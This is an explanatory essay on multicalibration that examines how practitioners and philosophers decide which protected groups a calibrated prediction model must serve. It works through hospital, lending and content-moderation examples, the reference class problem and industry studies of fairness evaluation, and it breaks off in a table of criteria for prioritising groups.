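# Naming protected groups or naming protected features: how to decide whom a calibrated model protects

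## What does it mean to calibrate a model for a group, and what must be specified first?

A model that predicts probabilities is calibrated if, among the people to whom it gives a predicted probability p, a share p turn out to have the outcome. Similarly, if a weather forecast is calibrated, it rains on 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain. Hospitals, lenders, advertisers and content moderators act on predicted probabilities, and calibration lets them interpret those probabilities as actual frequencies. But calibration concerns the average over everyone who receives the same prediction, and the prediction can be right on average while being wrong for each group among them.

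Since 2017, machine learning researchers have studied a stricter property called multicalibration, which requires calibration in many possibly overlapping groups at once. To check or enforce it, someone must first decide which groups count. They can either write a membership rule for each group or list columns of data, such as age and country, and have a method search for the groups.

### Calibration within a group

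Suppose a hospital's model predicts the chance that a patient will return as an emergency within a month of going home. If the model gives 1,000 patients a score of 0.30 and 300 of them return, it is calibrated at that score.

If we divide the same patients by age, 150 of the 600 who are under 65 come back (25%), as do 150 of the 400 who are 65 or older (37.5%). The score is 5 percentage points too high for the younger patients and 7.5 points too low for the older ones. The two errors cancel in the total because the model predicted 30 returns too many in the younger group and 30 too few in the older one. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) describes the same failure in a hospital risk score, where calibration over the whole population doesn't guarantee calibration for older patients or the patients of a particular clinic.

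Calibration within a group applies the original definition to the members of that group alone. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (Loi and Heitz, 2022) describes 100 released prisoners who each have a score of 0.8, and 80 of them reoffend, as predicted. Of the 100, 81 are men, all but one of whom reoffend, and 19 are women, none of whom do. The score is therefore too low for the men and far too high for the women.

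Loi and Heitz distinguish within-group calibration from between-group calibration, which requires only that a given score correspond to the same outcome frequency in every group, even if that frequency differs from the score. If 40% of younger patients and 40% of older patients with a score of 0.30 came back, the score would mean the same thing for both groups but be wrong for both. Multicalibration builds on within-group calibration, which is more demanding because a score that is right in every group also means the same thing in every group.

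### Why this counts as a fairness matter

A doctor who trusts the score of 0.30 overestimates the risk of the younger patients and underestimates that of the older ones. Which error does damage depends on the decision. Suppose the hospital sends a nurse to every patient, young or old, whose risk is at least one in three. None of the 1,000 patients gets a visit, although the older ones, at 37.5%, qualify. If the cut-off is 28% instead, all 1,000 get a visit, including the 600 younger patients, whose actual risk is below it.

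Loi and Heitz use a film recommender to show how miscalibration causes harm. A viewer gains 1 point from watching a film she likes, loses 1 from watching a film she dislikes and gets 0 from not watching. If the probability that she likes the film is p, watching is worth 2p − 1 on average, so the best rule is to watch whenever p exceeds 0.5. With probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, this rule gains the viewer an average of a quarter of a point per film. If the scores are calibrated for women but not for men, men who follow the same rule will watch some films they should have skipped and skip some they should have watched, so they will be worse off unless every wrong score still falls on the correct side of 0.5, which is unlikely.

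Equal error rates do not fix this. Two groups may watch the same number of films they should have skipped, but if the true probabilities are near 0.1 in one group and near 0.4 in the other, the first group loses about 0.8 on each such film and the second about 0.2.

The same paper also constructs a case in which a lack of group calibration is not discrimination. A judge decides on parole using a "high risk" or "low risk" label that is not calibrated between men and women. The only harm counted is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended, and men and women who would not have reoffended are kept in prison at the same rate. Neither sex is worse off, so there is no discrimination under the paper's definition. The paper concludes that fairness requires group calibration in some uses of a score and not in others. When the outcome is more common in one group than in the other, an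 imperfect predictor cannot have both calibration between groups and equal error rates. The hospital is more like the film recommender than the parole case, because what a patient gains from a visit depends on that patient's own risk.

Calibration within one large group can still allow discrimination. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017), which introduced multicalibration, describes a hypothetical lender and a community whose members are, on average, unlikely to repay. The lender puts its modelling effort into other customers and gives everyone in the community the same low score. If that score equals the community's average repayment rate, it is perfectly calibrated for the community, but the lender refuses the members who would have repaid along with the rest. Protecting those who would have repaid also requires calibration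 in smaller groups within the community.

The strictest standard is calibration for every possible combination of characteristics, which is often unattainable. In a November 2024 blog post, Jessica Hullman places multicalibration between that ideal and calibration in aggregate.

### The definition

Researchers have written the definition down in several ways. The version used here comes from Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGRAD*, which presents MCGrad, a multicalibration method that Meta runs on hundreds of its models. A model f is α-multicalibrated if, for every group h and every score interval g,

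|E[ h(X) · g(f(X)) · (Y − f(X)) ]| ≤ α · τₕ(f)

The symbols have these meanings:

- X is the data about a person, and f(X) is the probability that the model predicts for that person.
- Y is the outcome, 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Y − f(X) is therefore the amount by which the prediction fell short.
- h(X) is 1 if the person belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. The set of all the groups under consideration is written H.
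- g(f(X)) is 1 if the person's score lies in the chosen interval, say from 0.25 to 0.35, and 0 otherwise.
- E is the average over the whole population, and the upright bars discard the sign, so that scores that are too high and scores that are too low count alike.
- τₕ(f) is a scale for the group, and α is the tolerance. A smaller α is stricter, and α = 0 means perfect multicalibration.

Multiplying by h and g removes everyone outside the group or the interval, leaving the difference between actual and predicted outcomes for the rest, averaged over the whole population. Suppose the hospital's 1,000 patients are the whole population. The younger group had 150 actual returns and 180 predicted, a difference of −30, or −0.03 per person in the population. The older group had 150 actual returns and 120 predicted, a difference of +30, or +0.03 per person. For all patients together, the difference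 is zero. The model is therefore perfectly multicalibrated if H contains only the group "everyone", but not if H contains the two age groups.

The scale τₕ sets how much error each group may have. Setting it to 1 gives all groups the same allowance. Tax and colleagues instead set it to the square root of E[h(X) f(X)(1 − f(X))], where f(X)(1 − f(X)) is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability f(X). τₕ is then about 0.355 for the younger patients and 0.290 for the older ones. Dividing 0.03 by each gives 0.085 and 0.104, so the hospital's model meets the definition for both age groups only if the tolerance α is at least 0.104.

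Other versions measure error or membership differently, but they still need H. Okoroafor adds up the errors over all the model's predicted values, while Tax and colleagues bound each interval separately. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) notes that later theory allows membership to be a weight between 0 and 1. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) still defines the property over a "prespecified collection" of protected subsets.

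### Size of the error and evidence of error

A hospital tests its model on a finite number of patients, so some of the gap between scores and outcomes will be due to chance. Tax and colleagues therefore ask separately whether the miscalibration is large and whether there is statistical evidence of any.

They measure the size of the miscalibration with the Estimated Cumulative Calibration Error (ECCE). To compute it, they order people by score, add up Y − f(X) over each unbroken stretch of scores, take the largest total regardless of sign, and divide it by the number of people. The older common measure first sorts scores into bins, so its result depends on the choice of bins. Every patient in the hospital has the same score, so there is only one stretch, and the ECCE is 30/600 = 0.05 for the younger patients and 30/400 = 0.075 for the older ones.

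To measure the strength of the evidence for miscalibration, they divide the ECCE by σₕ, the standard deviation that chance alone would give the group's average outcome if the scores were right. For the 400 older patients, σₕ is the square root of 0.21/400, about 0.023, and the ratio is 3.3. For the younger patients, the ratio is 2.7. If the hospital had a tenth as many patients, and 15 of 60 younger patients and 15 of 40 older patients came back, the errors would still be 0.05 and 0.075, but the ratio for the older group would drop to 1.0, which chance could easily produce.

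The Multicalibration Error (MCE) is the largest of these ratios over all the groups in H:

MCE(f) = max over h in H of ECCEₕ(f) / σₕ(f)

With the two age groups, the MCE is 3.3 in the large hospital and 1.0 in the small one. Tax and colleagues prove that, with the scale given above, a model is α-multicalibrated on a data set of n people exactly when its MCE is at most α√n. The large hospital's figures match this, since 0.104 times the square root of 1,000 is 3.3.

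*Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) proposed the metric and gave reasons for its two steps. In the paper's experiments, results that weren't divided by the noise level were mostly noise, because tiny groups show big gaps by chance. Taking the maximum identifies the group that most needs repair, and it matches the original idea that a model is multicalibrated only if it is calibrated for every group.

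Because of the division, the MCE can be low even when the model makes a serious error on a group with too few patients to confirm it. If 20 of the patients formed their own group and 10 of them came back, the error would be 0.20, nearly three times that of the older patients, but the ratio would be only 1.95.

An MCE slightly above 2 is weak evidence of miscalibration, although MCGrad's documentation, *Metrics Module*, treats a ratio above 2 as a sign of it. Tax and colleagues put the average ratio of a perfectly calibrated model at about 1.6 in large samples, and the largest of several hundred such ratios will tend to be higher by chance.

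### Membership rules and columns of data

Every formula so far contains h, so someone or something has to supply it. According to Tax and colleagues, users usually have to write yes-or-no rules such as "is an adult in the US?", rather than just say that age and country matter. Four terms distinguish the parts of this task.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Protected attribute | A characteristic that a law or policy names | Age |
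| Protected feature | A column of data over which a method must look for miscalibrated groups by itself | Age in years; country |
| Group membership indicator | A yes-or-no rule that says whether a person belongs to a group | "Is an adult in the US" |
| Protected group | The people who satisfy the rule, for whom predictions must be calibrated | All adults in the US |

An attribute may have no column in the data, as when a law names race but the company has never recorded it. Even when there is a column, it doesn't define the group by itself. For example, a column of ages can't identify who "is an adult in the US" until someone chooses an age of majority.

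Two columns of data, such as age and country, can define many groups. Suppose age has three bands (under 18, 18 to 64, 65 and over) and country has two values, the US and Canada. There are six unbroken age ranges (three single bands, two adjacent pairs and all ages) and three choices of country (the US, Canada or both). That makes 18 groups, and a 30-year-old American belongs to eight of them. With 80 separate ages and 50 countries, there are 3,240 age ranges and so 162,000 groups of the form "aged between a and b in country c", not counting groups that combine countries.

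No test checks every group that features can define, so a test that starts from features needs a procedure for picking groups. Guy and colleagues propose choosing a feature at random, splitting the population at the median of that feature's distinct values, keeping one side at random, and repeating until about ten people remain. The test includes every group produced along the way. The MCGrad software instead combines feature values directly. By default, it uses at most three values or bins per feature, combines at most three features, and stops at 1,000 groups. For age and country alone, this gives roughly 16 groups, including the whole population. An MCE computed from features therefore depends on these settings as well as on the model.

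### Correcting the scores

Most work on multicalibration corrects the scores of an existing predictor, the base model, without retraining it. This is called post-processing, and it requires a set of people for whom the base model's score, the outcome and the relevant features are all known. In the hospital, the correction replaces 0.30 with 0.25 for patients under 65 and with 0.375 for the others. It also slightly reduces the mean squared error of the predictions, from 0.210 to 0.206. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that post-processing can achieve multicalibration in general without increasing squared error.

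Ordinary recalibration cannot fix this. Isotonic regression, a widely used method, maps each old score to a single new one, so all 1,000 patients would still share a score. Recalibrating each group separately is not enough either when groups overlap, as Okoroafor points out. A 70-year-old from a clinic with unusually low return rates would need a higher score as an older patient and a lower one as a patient of that clinic.

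Many newer methods make the correction with gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about a person's features ("65 or older?", then "in the US?"), and each end point, or leaf, holds a number. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, fits each one to the errors left by the earlier trees, and adds up their outputs. When the outcome is yes or no, the error is Y − f(X), the same quantity as in the definition of multicalibration. The trees usually add to the logarithm of the odds, which keeps the final prediction between 0 and 1. Each tree makes only a small change, which limits how much the model fits noise.

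Each leaf of a decision tree is also a membership indicator, since a person either reaches it or does not. A tree trained on the hospital's data could split at age 65, even though nobody had named the two age groups, because the average error is −0.05 among younger patients and +0.075 among older ones. MCGrad relies on this when it takes a list of features instead of a list of groups.

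## Why does it matter which groups are chosen?

Whether the hospital's model counts as calibrated depends on whether the list of groups includes the two age groups. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) points out that the choice of groups is independent of the choice of a definition of calibration. The groups therefore need their own justification, which the most common argument for group calibration doesn't provide.

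### Equal scores and equal meaning

Many writers on algorithmic fairness defend group calibration by saying that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for different groups. If a score of 0.8 corresponds to an 80% risk for both Black and white defendants, a judge can read it without considering the defendant's race. The philosopher Brian Hedden writes that if the same score stands for different risks in the two groups, this seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group.

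Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, calls this the Same Meaning picture and argues that group calibration can't guarantee the same meaning. A defendant has a race, a sex, an age and many other characteristics, and a score that is right on average for people of one race may be wrong on average for people of one sex. Someone must therefore decide which of a person's groups to use before they can say what a score means for that person.

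### The reference class problem

Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem, and Hu traces it to John Venn and Hans Reichenbach. Suppose an insurer wants to know the probability that Alice will die within the next 12 months. That year happens only once, so nobody can observe how often she dies in it. The insurer can only count deaths among people who resemble her.

A reference class is the set of people in that count, such as 65-year-old women with a history of high blood pressure. But Alice also belongs to many other classes, such as people with her weight or people with her job, and each may have a different death rate. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) use this example in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* to ask what could make one of these rates a better estimate than the rest.

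Each detail the insurer uses about Alice shrinks the class, and if it uses everything it knows, the class contains only Alice and there is no rate to measure. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem of choosing a class arises in every major interpretation of probability, and he doubted that anyone would find a general rule for picking the right one.

### Eight groups with the same score

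Hu illustrates the problem with eight equal-sized groups. Everyone in them has a risk score of 8, which means a probability of 80%.

| Race | Age | Sex | Share with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 35 | Male | 80% |
| Black | 35 | Female | 80% |
| Black | 20 | Male | 100% |
| Black | 20 | Female | 60% |
| White | 35 | Male | 100% |
| White | 35 | Female | 60% |
| White | 20 | Male | 90% |
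| White | 20 | Female | 70% |

The four Black groups average 80%, and so do the four white groups. The scores are also right for 35-year-olds and for 20-year-olds, and even for each combination of race and age. But the men average 92.5% and the women 67.5%, so the scores are not calibrated by sex.

Emily is white, 20 and female. Her score of 8 corresponds to a rate of 80% if we go by her race or her age, 67.5% if we go by her sex, 65% if we combine her sex with either her race or her age, and 70% if we use all three. As we add features, the estimate falls from 67.5% for women to 65% for white women, then rises to 70% for white women aged 20. Adding another feature, such as disability, could change it again.

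Jamal is Black, 35 and male, and also has a score of 8. His score and Emily's both stand for 80% when people are grouped by race, but when they are grouped by sex, his stands for 92.5% and hers for 67.5%. Anyone who concludes from calibration by race that the two scores mean the same thing assumes race is the right reference class for both people. If it is, as Hu points out, no further fact about either person should change the estimate, which is hard to believe.

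The argument would still fail if someone had a general method for finding each person's right reference class, because they could then look up the rate in that class and would not need calibration to interpret the score.

Hu suspects that writers overlooked the problem because their examples describe people by a single feature. The hospital example has the same limitation, since its patients differ only in age.

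Correcting Hu's scores for sex alone would create new errors. If every man had a score of 92.5% and every woman 67.5%, the scores would be calibrated by sex but no longer by race, because the outcome rate is 90% among the Black men and 95% among the white men. Jamal's original score matched the rate in his row of the table, but his new score would be 12.5 points too high.

### Calibration in every group

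Requiring calibration in every possible group would avoid having to choose groups, but only a perfect predictor can achieve it. Hu proves this by constructing a group from the predictor's mistakes.

If a predictor is imperfect, at least one person's score differs from their outcome, which is either 1 or 0. The predictor is then not calibrated in the group of everyone who shares that person's score and outcome, because the share of the group with the outcome is exactly 1 or 0 and the score is a different number. In the hospital, for example, the 300 patients who came back form a group with a score of 0.30 and a return rate of 100%.

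This is an odd group to protect, since nobody could have identified its members in advance. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) make a similar point about the people a classifier gets wrong. They compare demanding fairness for those people to overfitting, which means fitting a model to noise.

A more reasonable standard is calibration in every group that the recorded features can define. The predictor must then give each combination of features its true outcome rate. Statisticians call such a predictor Bayes optimal, and *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* describes it as the only one trustworthy for all individuals. For Hu's table, it would need eight scores, including 70% for Emily and 80% for Jamal. With many features, most combinations have too few people to measure a rate. Even the eight scores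 could be wrong for disabled people, because the table has no column for disability.

### Fairness gerrymandering

A model can treat every group on a list fairly and still be unfair to smaller groups within them. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, and it can be deliberate or accidental. They imagine a population divided evenly by race and gender, and a classifier that accepts all Black men, all white women and nobody else. It accepts half of each race and half of each gender, so it looks fair on either attribute alone, even though it rejects every Black woman and every white man.

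Calibration can fail in the same way. Suppose 400 loan applicants all have a predicted repayment probability of 0.50, and their actual repayments are as follows:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| White | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Total | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

The scores are perfectly calibrated by race and by gender but wrong by 30 percentage points in each of the four combinations. A lender that requires a repayment probability of at least 0.60 will turn down all 400 applicants, including the Black men and white women, 80% of whom would have repaid.

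These cases are invented, but Kearns and colleagues report that standard machine learning methods produced similar violations on real data. Testing combinations of the listed attributes would catch such violations, but not the error in Hu's table, where the scores pass for race, age and every combination of the two, and fail only when tested by sex, which is not a listed attribute.

The list of groups grows quickly as attributes are added. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count 2,592 combinations in a European example that doesn't even include age.

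More than one way of dividing people can matter in the same data. Stewart (2022), in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment*, recalls the news outlet ProPublica's 2016 analysis of how COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, scored defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white ones to have a high risk score. A companion article found a similar amount of bias in error rates against women. Stewart also proves that removing certain forms of bias for one way of classifying people can make it impossible to remove them for another.

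### Protecting groups instead of individuals

A defender of calibration could concede that calibration doesn't settle what Emily's score means, but say that it protects women as a group. Hu replies that an algorithm gives scores to individual women and that there is no separate "woman score". A statement about the average woman does little to help a judge decide about Emily, and is little comfort to her if her own score is wrong.

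Hu tests this kind of group fairness on an example from the philosopher Benjamin Eva, in which a model scores drivers by credit history alone. Drivers with good credit get a risk score of 5%, and those with bad credit get 10%. The actual risk is 3.75% for all young drivers, 2.5% for old drivers with good credit and 5% for old drivers with bad credit. Old drivers are therefore safer than young drivers with the same score if their credit is good, and riskier if it is bad. Eva considers the model fair to both age groups because these differences offset each other. Hu objects that this doesn't help the old driver with good credit, who is worse off than a young driver with the same score.

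Hedden asks whether a score is unfair to a person *because of* their membership in a group, a position between fairness to individuals and fairness to groups. Hu answers that calibration statistics can't show this. They can show that scores are too high for women on average, but not that a particular woman's score is too high because she is a woman, rather than because she is a white woman or a 20-year-old woman. Establishing the reason requires other evidence, such as that the model's training data included very few women.

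Hu is right that group averages don't fix the meaning of one person's score. But group calibration can also be defended by the harm that wrong scores do. Suppose the outcome in Hu's table is reoffending, and a judge detains everyone with a risk score of at least 75%. The judge will detain all eight groups, although the actual risk is below 75% in three of them, all made up of women. Testing by sex gives a warning of this, but testing by race and age does not. A similar argument applies to Loi and Heitz's film recommender, because the men who rely on its miscalibrated scores lose out on average, whatever any single score means.

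Hu allows for this argument, noting that people who value fairness to groups may not be persuaded by the objection and that calibration can still help uncover other kinds of unfairness. But an argument from average harm depends heavily on which groups are chosen, because errors within a group can cancel out.

### Better predictions without a settled meaning

Even if nobody can say which group is the right one for Emily, checking more groups can still improve the predictions. Roth and colleagues give a procedure for two people who have the same data but different models:

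1. Find everyone for whom the two predictions differ by more than a chosen margin.
2. Separate the people for whom model A predicts the higher probability from those for whom model B does.
3. Compare each model's average prediction with the actual outcome rate in both sets. If the models disagree about many people, at least one model must be substantially wrong on at least one set.
4. Shift that model's predictions on that set until their average matches the outcomes, then start again.

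Each correction reduces a model's squared error by at least a fixed amount, so the process must stop. It stops only when the models agree about almost everyone. Nobody has to list groups beforehand, because the disagreements between the models determine which groups to check.

Suppose model A gives everyone in Hu's table 80%, while model B gives men 92.5% and women 67.5%. Model A is wrong about both sexes, and after two corrections it matches model B. Its squared error falls from 0.160 to 0.144. Both models now give Emily 67.5%, though the rate in her row is 70%, and Jamal 92.5%, though the rate in his is 80%. Model A's prediction for Jamal is now worse, even though its overall error has fallen. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure guarantees that the models agree, not that they are right. Someone with a third model, which used race as well as sex, could start the process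 again.

The models will still disagree about a few people. Roth and colleagues suggest that, because these people are few, a panel of experts could examine their cases, or the decision-maker could use whichever prediction favours the person.

*Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) calls this procedure a practical solution to the reference class problem. Hu accepts that calibrating for more groups may make individual predictions more accurate, but denies that it makes scores mean the same thing, since an imperfect model will still be miscalibrated for some groups. An insurer that mainly wants fewer errors can be satisfied with the procedure, but Emily can't learn from it whether her 8 is comparable to Jamal's.

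Höltgen and Williamson (2023), in *On the Richness of Calibration*, hold that there is no "correct" way to group people. They criticise fixed, non-overlapping groups for pigeonholing each person, and propose also measuring calibration among the people most similar to a given individual, which they regard as a kind of individual fairness. But this requires a measure of similarity, and the choice of measure affects the result. A measure that ignores age puts Emily among white women, whose rate is 65%, while a measure that ignores sex puts her among white 20-year-olds, whose rate is 80%. Höltgen and Williamson concede that data rarely come with a principled measure, and suggest using several groupings to rely less on any one.

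### Choosing the groups one cares about

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, goes further and writes that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". On this view, a probability is the output of a prediction method, not a property of Emily or her future. The method picks out some facts about her and turns them into a number. Different methods may be calibrated on different sets of people, so we can choose one that we expect to be calibrated on the sets we care about.

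One of the paper's examples is the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. They presumably took the figure from data on women with a particular genetic mutation, and doctors who used other categories might have given her another number. Höltgen thinks she could rightly regard 87% as her own risk, as long as she understood that it depended on the method.

According to Höltgen, predictions are useful for decisions only if they are calibrated on sets of events that matter equally to the person deciding. The expected gains and losses then add up to the actual total. Comparing every possible combination of decisions this way would require perfect predictions, as in Hu's proof.

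This is a reasonable answer for someone choosing a forecast for their own use. It is less helpful when one party makes the decision and another suffers from the errors. A lender that gains or loses the same amount on every loan can correctly forecast its total income from the 400 applicants with a score of 0.50, because 200 of them repay. The lender might earn more with a model that better separates people who repay from people who don't, but it doesn't need calibration by race and gender together to get the total right. The Black men and white women among these applicants need that calibration if the lender charges them the interest rate for a 50% chance of repayment, because 80% of them repay.

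Someone must therefore decide whose errors count, and the answer can change. Stewart borrows an example from the economist Amartya Sen: people who wear size 8 shoes do not normally need protection as a group, but they could if size 8 shoes were extremely hard to find. Eva would choose groups by their social, political and economic history. Stewart thinks present deprivation may matter too, so we may often have to reconsider which groups suffer discrimination.

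## Why do practitioners find it hard to list the groups?

In a company, the decision about whose errors count often falls to the people who build the model. Tax and colleagues found that many engineers at Meta struggled to define the relevant groups and had no guidelines for doing so. They give three reasons why methods that need a list are hard to use in practice:

- The team may not have settled on a list.
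- The list may change, for example because of a new law or company policy, and someone then has to update the model.
- The team may want better predictions overall and have no particular group in mind.

These reasons come from the authors' experience at Meta. They did not measure how many teams had each problem, and the reasons also help their case for MCGrad, which doesn't need a list of groups. But other researchers' interviews and surveys support the first reason. The third is not really a difficulty with listing groups, since a team that only wants to find its model's errors has no groups to list.

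A team without a settled list may not know which attributes matter, where to divide them, which combinations to include, or who has the authority to decide. These problems are easy to confuse, but they call for different remedies. For example, local knowledge helps a team find the right attributes, but it doesn't give the team permission to act on them.

Suppose a company runs a social network in 40 countries and uses a model to predict the probability that a comment is abusive. The company removes comments that score above 0.80 and sends those between 0.50 and 0.80 to a human moderator. If the scores are too high for some group's comments, the company will delete too many harmless comments from that group. A team of engineers in California has to list the groups for which the scores must be calibrated.

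### Which attributes matter

Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at 10 major companies. They then surveyed 267 practitioners to see how common the interviewees' problems were. Most interviewees wanted help identifying which groups to consider for a given product. The researchers asked 80% of the survey respondents about this, and 62% of those said such help would be at least "very" useful.

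That figure measures how many people wanted help, not how many had drawn up a bad list. The researchers had sought out teams whose products had been in the news for unfairness, so the interviewees were probably more motivated than most. A lack of interest is therefore unlikely to explain their difficulty.

One interviewee, a technical director, said that people usually start with attributes like ethnicity and gender, although the groups should depend on the domain and the problem. For essay-scoring software, the groups that matter might be native and non-native speakers. A scoring model could be right on average for every ethnicity and gender and still give non-native speakers scores that are too low.

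According to *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), a typical assessment still begins with legally protected attributes such as gender and race, their combinations, and features that may indirectly reveal them, as foreign worker status might reveal race. It would include native-speaker status only if someone noticed its connection to a protected attribute or thought of it separately.

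Several of the teams that Holstein and colleagues interviewed met to imagine everything that could go wrong with their product. This approach is limited by the team's knowledge. A developer of image-captioning software recalled complaints that the system recognised celebrities from some countries but misidentified major ones from others. The team couldn't just add more pictures of Taiwanese celebrities, because nobody on it knew what they looked like. Many teams learned about such failures from their customers. In the survey, 51% of respondents said it was at least "very" accurate that their team often found serious problems only after releasing a product.

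In *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification*, Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues (2023) asked 24 practitioners with experience in AI, recruited through four US institutions, to choose between three models that flag toxic comments. Each participant ran ten checks and could use ready-made examples or make up their own. They defined a group by typing words such as "hindu" or "disabled", and the tool showed how well each model did on comments containing those words.

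Participants said they had trouble coming up with groups, although together they ran 62 checks on groups of their own, covering race, religion, sexuality, age, social class, politics, occupation and disability. They ranked this part of the tool the least helpful of four and the ready-made groups the most helpful, and one asked for examples of groups beyond religion and ethnicity. A real team would have more time, and the range of the 62 checks suggests that several people together can produce a much better list than one person. Two-thirds of the practitioners Holstein and colleagues asked wanted tools for pooling such knowledge between teams.

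The moderation team in California must first decide whether to define groups by who writes a comment or by whom it mentions. Ashktorab and colleagues used mentions. One of their models wrongly flagged about 40% of the harmless comments that contained words such as "black" or "african american", whoever wrote them. A model can also misjudge comments written by members of a group, for instance because their dialect was rare in the training data. The two definitions need different data, since the text of a comment shows whom it mentions but often not who wrote it.

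The team must then find out which attributes matter in each of the 40 countries. Engineers in California would probably think of race and religion but might not think of caste, which is a common basis for abuse in India.

### Where to divide an attribute

After choosing an attribute, a team still has to turn it into groups. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) goes through the choices involved in a disaggregated evaluation, which measures a system's performance separately for each group. Its main example is software that analyses faces.

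Social categories, such as race and gender, are distinct from properties that an observer can see, such as skin tone and hairstyle. Social categories matter because they define some of the most disadvantaged groups, but they differ between cultures and change over time. It can also be hard to establish which category applies to a person, since official documents may contradict what people say about themselves, and guessing from appearance can be wrong and offensive.

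Observable properties avoid some of this trouble, but they also need a dividing line. Barocas and colleagues ask how short a person's hair has to be to count as "short", and why anyone would care about hair length apart from its connection with gender. A test of people with short hair also shows little about how the system treats women.

In the moderation case, the team could group writers by ethnicity or by dialect. Most people associate discrimination more with ethnicity than with dialect, but the company may not know writers' ethnicity, and categories that make sense in Brazil may not in Malaysia. Dialect is visible in the text, but dialects have no sharp boundaries. Even a single language can be too broad a group. The verb *coger* is an everyday word for "take" in Spain and a vulgar one in Mexico, so a model trained mostly on Mexican comments might score comments from Spain too high.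 If the team tests all Spanish-language comments together, errors in the two countries could offset each other.

Age looks easier because it is a number, but the result can depend on the cut-off. Suppose 1,000 comments all have a score of 0.60, and moderators later establish which of them were abusive:

| Age of writer | Comments | Abusive | Share abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 to 17 | 200 | 80 | 40% |
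| 18 to 24 | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| 25 and over | 600 | 360 | 60% |

If the team divides writers at 25, the scores look perfect, because 60% of the comments by younger writers (240 of 400) are abusive. If it divides them at 18, the score is 20 percentage points too high for minors. It is too low for adults by only 5 points, because the accurate scores of the older adults dilute the error for those aged 18 to 24. An engineer who picked 25 because the marketing department uses it would conclude that age doesn't matter.

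Someone who knows the product can often suggest a sensible cutoff. For example, many platforms treat minors differently, which is a reason to divide users at 18. But the model's errors may not change at that age.

### Which combinations to include

Barocas and colleagues recommend reporting results for single attributes and for combinations of attributes. Their example is Gender Shades, a study of three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The systems made more errors on women with darker skin than on women overall or on people with darker skin overall.

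The moderation team has many more possible groups. Its 40 countries, four age bands, three gender categories and ten categories for the people a comment mentions produce 9,020 groups, counting those that leave some attributes open. According to Tax and colleagues, production models with hundreds of features can have tens of thousands of potential groups.

Nobody can consider 9,020 groups one at a time, and many of them would be too small to test. If the company has 100,000 comments that moderators have checked, spread evenly over the 4,800 narrowest combinations, each combination has about 21 comments. Real comments are spread far less evenly. Gender Shades found that women with darker skin appeared in only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two face datasets, so it introduced a new dataset made from photographs of members of parliament from six countries.

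A team could keep only the combinations that seem important, but this takes the same knowledge as choosing the attributes, and people may not think of combinations unprompted. In the study by Ashktorab and colleagues, only 5% of the groups that participants created drew on more than one kind of identity. One participant entered "BIPOC" (Black, Indigenous and people of colour) and "transgender" together, but the tool apparently selected comments containing either word, which would make even this group broader than the intersection of the two.

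Barocas and colleagues distinguish confirmatory from exploratory evaluations. A confirmatory evaluation is meant to give conclusive evidence, so its designers state their hypotheses clearly and account for other factors that could explain a difference. This is most feasible for a few important groups. An exploratory evaluation can cover more groups, but its findings are only leads. The moderation team could scan many combinations of attributes and then retest the most suspicious ones on new comments. It would still have to choose the attributes, and it could miss errors in combinations with few comments.

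### Who has the authority to decide

Even with enough knowledge and data, a team could not settle the list if nobody had the authority to approve it. Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, studied how 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies make this decision. The teams' products included chatbots, text prediction and fraud detection. The researchers interviewed a product manager from each team. Seven of the teams then took part in two 90-minute workshops, where they planned a group-by-group evaluation of their own product.

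In the workshops, each team was asked who was most likely to get poor results from its system, which demographic factors were relevant, and which groups to examine within each factor. Participants wanted to consult experts and members of those groups, but their companies usually spoke only to customers and users. Many therefore relied on the experiences and identities of their team members. One product manager admitted that the harms the team was looking for might not be the ones that customers suffered.

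Every team listed more candidate groups than one evaluation could cover, and choosing among them caused more discussion than any other part of the workshops. Participants used four main criteria. The last column of the table shows how they apply to the moderation case.

| Criterion | How participants in the study by Madaio and colleagues used it | Likely effect on the moderation list |
|---|---|---|
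| Severity of harm | They could not measure harm directly, so they relied on their impressions; some wanted to multiply it by the number of people affected | A small minority that suffers badly may rank below a large group with a mild problem |
| Ease | Three of the seven teams considered how easily they could fix a problem; one team had quickly dealt with British English | Languages with plenty of checked comments come first |
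| Publicity | They asked how a failure would look in a headline or on social media | Groups that can make a complaint go viral come first |
| Customers and markets | Companies ranked languages and countries in tiers, mostly by business opportunity | Users in small or poor markets wait longest |

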